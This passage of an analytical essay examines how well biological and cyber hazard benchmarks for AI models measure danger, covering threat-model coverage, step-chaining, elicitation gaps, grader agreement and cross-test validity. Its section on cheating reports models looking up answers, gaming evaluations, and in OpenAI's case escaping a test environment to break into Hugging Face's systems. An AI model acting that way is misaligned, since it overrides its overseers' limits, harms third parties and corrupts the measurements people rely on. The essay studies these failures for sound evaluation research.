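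Which omissions matter depends on the attacker. A state weapons program already has laboratories and trained staff, and might want help with large-scale production or new agents, whereas a small cell may need help with nearly everything. Ackerman and colleagues think tests such as WMDP focus more on sophisticated threats, although low-skilled groups are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often don't state which attacker they have in mind, and proposes six attributes for describing one: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time. An evaluator who specifies these before writing a test can deliberately leave out the steps that attacker needs no help with.

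### Questions that test ordinary biology

Substantive validity partly requires that a test measure nothing besides the intended capability. This is difficult because an attacker and a biology student need to know many of the same things. The more a test relies on this shared knowledge, the more a model's score will rise when it simply gets better at biology.

Li and colleagues tried to exclude general facts that a model should retain, such as the role of mitochondria. They also preferred offensive knowledge to defensive knowledge, so that unlearning would do less damage to legitimate uses. Reflection AI uses general questions, but treats the results as context for its more specialized tests. Beam scored 48.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions on routine laboratory work and on which 33% is already better than the median expert biologist. This impressive score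 mostly reflects Beam's general ability in biology.

Ackerman and colleagues started with 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, written by experts and graduate students, and kept 1,361. They dropped questions that were easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and removed questions that apply to terrorism of any kind, such as how to communicate secretly.

This last cut is debatable, because an attacker who uses bacteria still has to communicate secretly. Without questions about secret communication, the score measures help with biology more cleanly but help with an attack less completely. Ackerman and colleagues set the removed questions aside for possible use in other safety tests, which would solve the problem if evaluators ran those tests as well.

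### Leaving out the dangerous questions

Li and colleagues replaced dangerous topics with related ones, both to avoid helping attackers and to comply with US export controls. Removing questions because they are too dangerous leaves coverage thinnest in the part of the threat model where help would do the most harm. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 questions, and models scored about as well on these as on the public ones. This result supports the use of substitutes for topics that both sets cover, but it provides no evidence about topics missing from both.

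Many designers also replace dangerous organisms with safer ones. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, argue that this may misrepresent what a model can do. Public information about laboratory work is generally scarcer for tightly controlled pathogens than for common laboratory bacteria, but much has been written about the use of some controlled pathogens as weapons. A model trained on these texts could perform worse with the dangerous organism than with its stand-in, or better on certain tasks. Ackerman and colleagues do not measure the difference, so their argument gives reason to doubt results from stand-ins but does not show the direction of any bias.

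Their own test names real pathogens. They consider this acceptable because the prompts are open-ended and come without model answers, so somebody who obtained the dataset would learn less from it. However, this means experts have to grade every response. The public version of the framework still omits the details of four of the nine categories, along with the ordered list of tasks, which could serve as a blueprint. Only vetted users can therefore compare the whole test with the whole threat model, and no reporting standard, including STREAM, can remove that limit.

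Coverage also depends on the threat model being right. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who worked on the framework has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. A test could cover everything in its threat model and still miss a route that a real attacker would find, because the threat model missed it too.

### Averages and chains

Designers of a test that covers every step still have to combine many results into one score, and they usually report the share of questions answered correctly. This average is misleading when every step is required, as in the invented trial of novice groups, because the chance of success is then the product of the chances of completing each step.

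Take a path with five required steps. An "even" model succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. An "uneven" model succeeds 97.5% of the time at four of them and 10% of the time at the fifth. Both average 80%. If the steps are independent, the chances of completing the whole path are:

Even model: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Uneven model: 0.975 × 0.975 × 0.975 × 0.975 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09

The even model is more than three times as likely to finish, but the average does not show this difference. Both the size of the difference and which model is more likely to finish depend on the conditions of the attack.

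| Condition | Even model | Uneven model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, independent steps | 33% | 9% |
| Up to three tries at each step | 96% | 27% |
| Unlimited tries, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack | 55% | 17% |
| A person reliably does the model's weakest step | 41% | 90% |
| Runs that succeed at a harder step always succeed at the easier ones | 80% | 10% |

If a step has an 80% chance of success, three tries raise that to 99.2%, since all three fail only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. This assumes that the attacker notices each failure and can try again. In a laboratory, a failure may use up materials or go unnoticed. In a computer network, it may alert a defender, as in the table's third row. In that case, the chance of eventually succeeding is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%, however many times the attacker is willing to try. A test with no defender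 is closer to the situation in the second row.

Human help reverses the order of the two models, even though their scores stay the same. An attacker who can do the fifth step without assistance raises the uneven model's chance of success from 9% to 90%, but raises the even model's chance to only 41%. The more dangerous model is therefore the one whose weakness the attacker can make up for, and an evaluator can't identify it without knowing what the attacker can do.

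Steps are rarely independent. A run in which the model has understood its target is likely to go well throughout, which raises the chance of finishing the path towards the chance of completing the weakest step. That is the upper limit for a single attempt, because finishing the path requires completing that step. Dependence can also lower the chance of finishing. If every run of the even model failed at exactly one step, with failures spread equally across the five steps, the model would still average 80% per step but never finish the path.

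There is an exact rule that does not assume independence:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Evaluators should therefore test each later step starting from where an attacker would be after succeeding at the earlier ones. Unrelated exam questions about each step don't do this.

Even the product of the steps' success probabilities is too simple a model for many attacks. Ackerman and colleagues prefer the word "schema" to "chain" because real attacks have loops and alternative routes. If two independent routes lead past an obstacle and each works half the time, an attacker who can try both gets past it 75% of the time. The experts who helped build the framework also labeled each task as essential or merely helpful, and only the essential tasks belong in the product.

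Plain totals are also flawed because they depend on how many questions the designers happened to write on each subject. If 20 questions depend on one underlying skill, a model that acquires that skill seems to have made 20 separate improvements. Ackerman and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which a model would look harmless because it scores only 25% on questions about practical know-how, but its correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task.

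### Half the steps and none of the machines

Meta's report on Code World Model directly compares steps with whole paths. Meta tested four models on ten practice machines from Hack The Box. It told each model what types of weakness the machine had and which intermediate steps to complete. When a model failed a step, Meta supplied the output of a successful attempt and let the model continue. Each model had ten attempts at each machine, and Meta counted the largest number of steps completed.

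On this generous count, the models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average. The best result on any single machine was 83%. No model fully compromised any of the ten machines.

A success rate of zero on the full task is close to what one would expect under the product rule. For example, six independent steps at 50% each would all succeed about 1.6% of the time. Someone who saw only the step scores might therefore overestimate how close these models were to breaking into a machine. Giving a model the answers to steps it failed is a sensible way to estimate the conditional probabilities that the exact rule requires, but it is imperfect because a model that receives an answer may lack the understanding needed to find it.

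Meta similarly writes that a complete intrusion requires a model to keep track of its situation and build on earlier steps throughout. In a separate set of 12 exploitation challenges that required carrying an attack through to the end, each model solved only one or two, all of them easy. The models had trouble managing long sequences and guessed when they should have used debugging tools.

Meta lists "benchmark coverage and construct validity" as the first limitation of both its cyber tests and its biological tests. It concedes that the biological tests concentrate on knowledge and experimental design and do not cover every ability that could help in real-world use. This somewhat weakens the case for releasing Code World Model, because that case rested on the model being no better than its rivals at what Meta tested.

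These results do not describe current frontier models. Code World Model has only 32 billion parameters, and the three models in the comparison date from 2025. The late-2026 frontier is far ahead of all four, and some models have taken over entire simulated company networks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

The product rule helps explain how such a change can seem sudden. When a model's success rate on each of five independent steps rises from 80% to 99%, the average rises by 19 percentage points, but the chance of completing the path rises from 33% to 95%. A developer who tracks only the average could miss most of the change.

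### Tests built from a sequence of steps

Some designers now start with the path to harm when choosing a test's tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles for biosecurity tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One principle is that tasks should correspond to steps on a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. The paper's example runs from choosing a pathogen, through obtaining a sample and ordering materials, to writing code for a laboratory robot, with a separate evaluation for each step.

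ABC-Bench has three tasks. In Fragment Design, the agent divides a DNA sequence into short pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join together. Screening Evasion also requires the pieces to get past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes code for an inexpensive robot that joins the pieces. An attacker with a robot depends less on manual laboratory skill, which changes what a test needs to cover.

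For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience who had used Python for at least two years. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI.

| Task | Mean score of human experts | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
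| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

All eight models in the study beat the median expert on the tasks they were willing to attempt.

The product of Gemini's three scores, 0.73, is not its chance of completing the sequence. The scores include partial credit for each criterion that an answer meets, so 0.78 is not a 78% chance of success, and a design that meets most of the criteria might not work at all. Screening Evasion also includes the work of Fragment Design, so multiplying the scores would count that work twice. Liu and colleagues report the scores separately and acknowledge that their tasks leave some steps on the path untested. They applied the principle when choosing tasks, but a score for the whole path would need all-or-nothing grading and tasks that cover the missing steps.

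The gap between models and human experts on ABC-Bench partly reflects skill at Python, which the comparison is not meant to measure. An agent can do most of the work by writing code, whereas a biologist would normally design DNA pieces by hand or with a dedicated tool, and several of the experts made programming errors. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, suggests in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that Screening Evasion may be the more relevant measure, since it required biological creativity and the experts were most competitive there. The reliance on code is less of a problem for the models' own scores, because an attacker's agent really would write code.

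Liu and colleagues also tested one task in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a robot to join DNA using a commercial kit, while a person ran the scripts and passed any error messages back to the model. All three experiments produced the expected DNA. This success rate was higher than in simulation, so the benchmark underestimated the model on this task, probably because the model had to keep correcting its script in the laboratory until it ran, whereas in the simulation it did not always check its work.

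The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework covers far more of the path, but it tests only written answers and only bacterial threats. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts linked to the 117 tasks and cut them to 1,010. They kept prompts that were relevant to an attack and hard to answer with an ordinary search, so that a good answer would be a sign of uplift.

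In a pilot, 15 experts graded 942 responses from an unnamed, openly available model. About 88% of the responses scored at least 6 out of 10 for accuracy, but only 42% scored that high for completeness. Only 10% scored at least 6 on all three of accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and 1% scored at least 8 on all three. The share that scored at least 6 on all three ranged from 0% for operational security to 16% for weaponization, though Ackerman and colleagues do not consider the differences between categories drastic.

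For individual responses, one of the framework's measures multiplies accuracy by completeness, so a correct but fragmentary answer earns little. The model's overall grade, between A- and B+, depends on the percentage of responses above a threshold and does not account for whether a task is essential. The grade therefore cannot distinguish a model whose few dangerous answers are scattered from one whose dangerous answers would all help with the hardest step. The researchers have already labeled the essential tasks, so they could fix this without writing new prompts.

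*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a paper on the vulnerabilities of AI agents that do biological research, makes the related criticism that the framework is mainly task-centric, with no explicit scale for escalation and no account of misuse from beginning to end. This is a fair criticism of the scoring but less so of the coverage, since the nine categories run from the decision to seek a weapon to its use.

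### When a model fails at one necessary step

Evaluators have a good reason to test only part of the path. If a model can't do a necessary step, it can't complete the path alone, however good it is at the other steps. The uneven model succeeds at the fifth step 10% of the time, so its chance of completing the path in any single attempt is at most 10%. Testing only that step could therefore be nearly as reassuring as testing all five. Li and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they treat a low WMDP score as more informative than a high one.

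The reply works only if the model really cannot do the step. Three of the eight models in ABC-Bench refused every Screening Evasion prompt, and Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the scores instead of counting them as failures. There must also be no way around the step, and the attacker must be unable to do it without the model. If a person can do the fifth step, the ceiling no longer applies. A model can also be useful without helping at every step, as in the invented trial of novice groups.

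David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. His claim and that of Li and colleagues fit different tests, although they seem to conflict. A model that breaks into a realistic network has demonstrated a danger, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. Passing an exam shows that a model has one of the things an attacker needs, and failing is evidence that the model lacks it. Krueger's point still limits how reassuring a failed exam is, because the exam covers only some of the ways a model could help an attacker.

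The larger practical difficulty is that models now fail fewer of these tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative. Once every new model passes a proxy, developers can't use it to rule anything out, and a pass is less informative than a failure. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that, after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. The RAND study also found harder tasks that still distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk, so these tasks remain useful as long as models still fail them.

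## Reliability of scores across runs, judges and prompts

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the model would fail again on another attempt, with another grader or with a reworded question.

A test needs some reliability to be valid. If half of the variance in models' scores is random noise, the scores can correlate with a perfect measure of danger at no more than about 0.71, the square root of one half, because the noise doesn't correlate with danger. But a reliable test can still be invalid, because a systematic error can recur in every run.

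Jacobs and Wallach focus on test-retest reliability, which is whether scores stay the same over time when the thing being measured has not changed. One of their examples is Universal Credit, a British benefits system that counted a claimant's income over a one-month window starting on the date they applied. Someone who received a £1,000 monthly wage on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The start date changed the result even though it has nothing to do with what a person earns. The wording of a prompt can distort a hazard score in the same way.

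"Measurement and Fairness" omits agreement between raters as less immediately relevant to quantitative methods. That makes sense for a formula that computes a teacher's score from exam results, but many hazard evaluations need someone to grade open-ended answers. In Reflection AI's trial with novices, one participant earned most of the better group's points, so the result depended heavily on one expert's opinion of one plan. Repeating the trial with the same expert would not show whether another expert would agree.

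### Elicitation gaps

Elicitation means the prompts, tools and settings that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. Allowing for imperfect elicitation and for cheating extends the error equation for height:

score = capability − elicitation gap + gain from contamination or cheating + random noise

Capability here means the score the model would earn honestly on this test with the best possible elicitation. The gap is the capability the evaluators failed to elicit. Contamination means the model saw the answers during training. Real errors may not simply add together, and the equation doesn't account for whether the test covers the right tasks.

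A hypothetical model has a capability of 0.70, a gap of 0.15 and no cheating. Over repeated runs, its average score converges on 0.55 rather than 0.70. Single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a score of 0.60 would trigger extra safeguards.

| Number of runs | Standard error of the average | Chance that the average reaches 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 16% |
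| 25 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.01 | Practically zero |

The model's capability is above 0.60, so the last column shows the chance that evaluators reach the right conclusion. With extra runs, they become more confident and more likely to reach the wrong one.

Gaps have many sources, including refusals. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists prompts, tools, time, user expertise and scaffolds (the software that lets a model plan and act) as factors that substantially change performance.

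Evaluators therefore shouldn't average over prompts as they average over runs. Suppose four prompts produce scores of 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65. The average, 0.525, is a fair guess at what a casual user would get. An attacker can try all four prompts and keep the best, so 0.65 is the better estimate of capability. An untried prompt might score even higher. However, the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, which evaluators can correct for by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

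The gap matters most when a developer uses a low score to rule out a dangerous capability, because the gap lowers scores. A developer who wants to rule out a capability of 0.60, and who thinks the gap could be as large as 0.15, needs a score below 0.45. The gap matters little when a score is used to show that a model is over a threshold. If a model's score of 0.65 is genuine and repeatable and the threshold is 0.60, better elicitation would only strengthen the conclusion that the model is over it. Nobody can observe the gap directly, so the best evidence of its size is how much scores rise when someone tries harder to elicit the capability.

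Unequal gaps also distort arguments about marginal risk. Two models with the same capability of 0.70 would score 0.55 and 0.65 if their gaps were 0.15 and 0.05. A developer making such an argument has little incentive to find the prompt that makes its own model look most dangerous.

### Agreement between graders

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If two graders each call 90% of responses harmless at random, they will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Agreement of 85% would then be barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for two graders, would be (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

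Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, looked for statistics of this kind in 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found none in 26 of them. He chose the papers to illustrate a range of problems, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole field. Five of the 55 also did no grading of their own. Three AI models coded the same papers independently. The four raters' agreement on which statistic each paper used was 0.83 after correcting for chance. Their agreement on whether the papers had used their statistics properly was only about 0.55, and their estimates of misuse ranged from 61% to 84%. The count of 26 is therefore much better supported than Caban's broader claim that about 80% of the papers fell short. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations that the AI raters gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

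Caban also argues that errors compound across the stages of an evaluation. If writing the tasks preserves 70% of the valid signal, simulating the users 80% and judging the results 75%, at most 42% survives. He presents this as a heuristic, and does not calculate it for any real benchmark because the figure for judging is always missing or undefined. The three percentages also measure different things, so it is unclear what their product would mean. The argument is a fair warning about long evaluation pipelines, but evaluators can't use it to correct a score.

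Caban proposes a more practical standard, which is that grading used to decide whether a company deploys a model should reach a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.80. If graders can't reach that, he thinks the concept should be defined more clearly, without lowering the standard. He cites a study in which three psychiatrists graded AI responses about mental health and barely agreed with one another. Graders deciding whether a model gave "meaningful" assistance could easily have the same trouble.

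### An AI judge and three experts

Expert graders are expensive, so many evaluators use an AI model as the judge. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology and compared their main judge, GPT-4o-mini, with three human experts. They report three scores for each model:

- Knowledge comes from multiple-choice questions and needs no judge. Jin and colleagues estimate it with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.
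- Defense runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the service is better at withholding hazardous help.
- Harm also runs from 0 to 100, but a higher score means more usable dangerous content. It covers only the responses in which a model complied.

The correlations between these scores across the twelve models were weak to moderate: 0.557 for knowledge and defense, 0.469 for knowledge and harm, and 0.326 for defense and harm. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the three scores measure different things, but twelve models are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% interval for knowledge and defense runs from 0.02 to 0.88, and none of the correlations is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Noise in the scores also weakens correlations, so the underlying abilities may be more closely related than the scores are.

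The comparison with experts is more informative. The experts graded 50 conversations for defense and 50 responses for harm without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names.

| Measure | Defense | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among the experts | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation between judge and experts | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Experts' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
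| Judge's score minus experts' score | 23.8 | 18.4 |

The judge roughly preserved the experts' ordering but gave much higher scores. A higher score means stronger defenses on one scale and more dangerous responses on the other, so the judge made the models' defenses look stronger, and their responses more dangerous, than the experts thought they were.

A developer can use a judge like this to help rank models, but not to determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a company requires a defense score of at least 70, and experts would give two models 50 and 60. A judge that adds 24 points gives them 74 and 84, which preserves their order but passes both models when both should fail.

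The judge's error varies, so subtracting 24 points from every score would not solve this. On defense, the judge scored 17 points above the experts for conversations it classified as safe, 31 points above for borderline ones and 40 points above for unsafe ones, where leniency does the most harm. Jin and colleagues try a more flexible correction for harm, fitted to the experts' scores, which lowers the models' averages from about 69–78 to about 52–56. This is sensible, but 50 responses are a small sample on which to base a release decision, and a different judge would need its own correction.

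Even the rankings should be read with caution, because the experts checked the order of individual conversations and responses, not of whole models. GPT-4o-mini scored responses from other GPT models 7.9 points higher than five alternative AI judges did on average, but scored those from other companies' models only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. That difference is large enough to reorder many of the twelve models, whose harm scores span only 8.6 points. The defense ranking is more reliable, since those scores range from 60.2 to 99.6 and the alternative judges put the models in almost the same order. However, AI judges may all be too lenient even when they agree with one another.

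Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers often validate AI judges by correlating the judges' scores with human ratings that are themselves inconsistent. This objection is weaker here because the experts agreed closely. But one expert's average defense score was about 11 points below the other two experts' averages, so even experts who largely agree can put a model on opposite sides of a threshold.

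FUSE also has an elicitation gap that changing the judge would not fix. Three Claude models returned empty replies in 68% to 79% of conversational turns, probably because a filter in the service had removed the text. Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a successful refusal, which is reasonable for scoring the service. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 for defense overall but 69.4 in conversations with no empty replies. Those conversations may not be typical, but the lower score is probably a better guide to how the model would respond to someone who had stolen its weights, because the thief could run it without the filter.

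### Scores that models earn by cheating

Many cyber evaluations avoid disputes between graders by having a program check the answer. The program applies the same rule every time, so its scores can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. Caban gives the example of a program that checks answers about the capital of France by searching for the word "Paris". It would accept an answer stating that Paris is not the capital. A program that checks flags in a hacking exercise has a similar weakness, because it accepts the right flag regardless of how the model got it.

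The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its old test records for cheating and found that models had looked up walkthroughs and answers to capture-the-flag challenges online. NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. This is the right definition for judging validity. If a task is supposed to test whether a model can break into a server, finding the answer online defeats the task's purpose even if nobody prohibited it.

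Every model the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations tried it at least some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder, citing the institute's data, gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because AISI's AI monitor may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, so cheating could distort comparisons between equally capable models. Asking the models about their own cheating is unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts themselves before publishing capability results.

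Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, faced this decision when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
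| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and repeating the tests would not show which scoring rule is right. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which keeps illegitimate successes out of the score. But a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task without cheating, in which case this rule widens the elicitation gap. The rule is therefore risky when the score is used to claim that a model is not capable, though it is cautious when the score is used to claim that the model is.

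In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a much more serious case. It had switched off some safeguards in an internal cyber evaluation to estimate its models' maximum capability. During the evaluation, the models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI initially said they did this to get information that would help them cheat. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes a later account, in which the models had already found a shortcut to the answers and the break-in did not improve their scores.

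On either account, scores obtained this way are not valid measures of the intended task. But the models had broken into a real company's systems, which is better evidence of dangerous capability than a high score on a simulation. OpenAI concluded that the abilities seen in tests carry over to real-world settings. One confirmed break-in shows that the models could do it under those conditions, but not how often they would succeed. An evaluator who marked the cheating as a failure and looked only at the resulting score could have treated a successful attack as evidence that the models were safe.

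## Convergent and discriminant validity across tests

Evaluators can compare a score with scores from other tests if they suspect that a lenient judge, a weak prompt or a leaked answer has distorted it. Tests of the same dangerous ability should rank models in roughly the same order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity).

Comparing hazard tests is difficult because evaluators don't have one that they know to be valid. Psychologists have long had the same problem. As the social scientist Donald Campbell put it, "we have only other invalid measures against which to validate our tests". Campbell's way around this was to measure the same thing in several imperfect ways that are as independent of one another as possible, as Thompson (2026) describes in *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*.

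### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a construct and a method. WMDP's biology questions, for example, test knowledge of biology in a four-option format. The construct and the method both affect the score, so two tests may agree because they share either one. Agreement that comes only from a shared method is called a method effect.

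Telling the two apart takes at least two constructs, each measured by at least two methods. The matrix sets out the correlation between every pair of tests, and Campbell and Fiske look for four things in it:

- Tests of the same construct by different methods should correlate well above zero.
- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between tests that share neither construct nor method.
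- They should also be higher than the correlations between tests of different constructs that happen to share a method.
- The constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

Meeting the first condition is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. Many published psychological tests failed to meet these conditions. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates may have had one overall opinion of each child that influenced all their ratings of that child.

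Three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while one of them, on recognizing people's mental states, correlated at 0.47 with an ordinary vocabulary test. Campbell and Fiske treat this as the classic case of a test invalidated by correlating too highly with a test of something else. A test of weapons knowledge is open to the same objection if it correlates as strongly with a general exam as with other tests of weapons knowledge.

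Campbell and Fiske also place reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). By that standard, the match between WMDP's public questions and the 122 that Li and colleagues withheld is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

### Two subjects and two formats

Suppose an evaluator gives many models a multiple-choice exam and an agent task in biology, and one of each in cybersecurity. The correlations in this example are invented.

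| | Biology exam | Cyber exam | Biology agent task | Cyber agent task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology exam | – | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Cyber exam | 0.85 | – | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Biology agent task | 0.55 | 0.50 | – | 0.85 |
| Cyber agent task | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 | – |

Tests that share a format correlate at 0.85, tests that share a subject at 0.55, and tests that share neither at 0.50. The two biology tests correlate well above zero and slightly more strongly than unrelated tests do. But the biology exam correlates much more strongly with the cyber exam than with the other biology test, so the matrix does not meet Campbell and Fiske's third condition.

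A simple model shows how little of each score is about its subject. Assume that a score is the sum of four independent parts:

score = general ability + skill at the format + ability in the subject + everything else

If each test's scores have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests equals the variance of the parts they share. Tests with neither format nor subject in common share only general ability, so general ability accounts for 0.50. Format accounts for 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35. Subject accounts for 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, so only 5% of the variation in biology exam scores would reflect anything specific to biology. The remaining 0.10 is noise and quirks of the individual test.

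The figure of 0.50 could not be very different. Given the 0.85 and the 0.55, the remaining correlations mathematically cannot average less than 0.40, and even at 0.40 the subject would account for only 15%. Adding more multiple-choice questions would not help, since they would have the same format. Averaging the biology exam with the biology agent task would cut the share due to format from 35% to about 23%, but would raise the share due to biology only from 5% to about 6%.

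An evaluator who saw only part of this matrix could easily misread it. Seen alone, the 0.55 correlation between the two biology tests looks like respectable convergent validity, and the 0.85 between the two exams looks like evidence that biological and cyber dangers grow together. Campbell and Fiske complained that published studies usually contained only parts of such a matrix.

Whether something counts as method or construct depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Using tools and recovering from mistakes are a distraction in a test of hazardous knowledge, but they are much of what an autonomous attack requires. If the evaluator wants to measure the ability to carry out such an attack, the 0.85 correlation between the agent tasks could therefore partly reflect skills that belong to the construct. It is hard to make the same argument for the exams, because answering four-option questions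 is not part of an attack.

Evaluators could fill in a real version of this matrix with WMDP's biology and cyber questions, ABC-Bench and Cybench. Liu and colleagues recommend that, where possible, a program score agent tasks by checking what the agent produced, which would at least keep a judge's habits out of the results. But they tested only eight models. With that few, the 95% interval is about 0.36 to 0.97 around a correlation of 0.85 and −0.25 to 0.90 around one of 0.55, so an evaluator could not tell the two correlations apart. With 53 models, the intervals would be about 0.75 to 0.91 and 0.33 to 0.71. Even these are too narrow, because models from the same family tend to resemble one another.

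### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Jacobs and Wallach, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, and the other 39, including WMDP, test safety concepts such as refusal and bias.

Existing benchmarks don't form a complete matrix of concepts and formats, because nobody designed them to. Desai and colleagues instead gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a shared label, and asked whether benchmarks with the same label agree better than benchmarks with different labels. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and another four because the rankings depended on how models formatted their answers. One of these required one-word answers but included 52 questions with two-word correct answers, such as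 "west north", and 47 models scored zero on those questions.

Their first method, rank correlation, ranks the models on each benchmark and correlates the ranks. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. Rank correlation ignores how high the scores are, so, as with FUSE's lenient judge, agreement on the order does not show whether a model crosses a threshold.

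Benchmarks for the same capability agreed fairly well, but those for the same safety concept often did not. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower, and many pairs of refusal, bias or safety-detection tests had correlations near or below zero. Two tests of "refusal" may therefore give a developer quite different results for the same models.

Weak agreement between two tests does not prove that either is bad. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health that need not rise and fall together. A biological attack also requires several abilities, so a test of acquiring materials could disagree with a test of laboratory troubleshooting even if both were sound.

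The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. A knowledge test agreed with a reasoning test about as well as with another knowledge test, so the separate labels added little. In contrast, the tests clearly distinguished refusal from over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, with an average correlation of −0.42.

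### One shared ability or two

The second method uses individual answers instead of overall rankings. It relies on the simplest model in item response theory:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

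For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this equation in two ways, either giving each AI model a single ability that covers both benchmarks or giving it a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers, used each version to predict them, and repeated this ten times with different answers hidden. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If separate abilities hardly improve the AUC, one ability describes both benchmarks nearly as well as two.

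| Benchmarks compared | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Pairs of capability benchmarks | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behavior and capability | 0.016 |
| Pairs with the same safety label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

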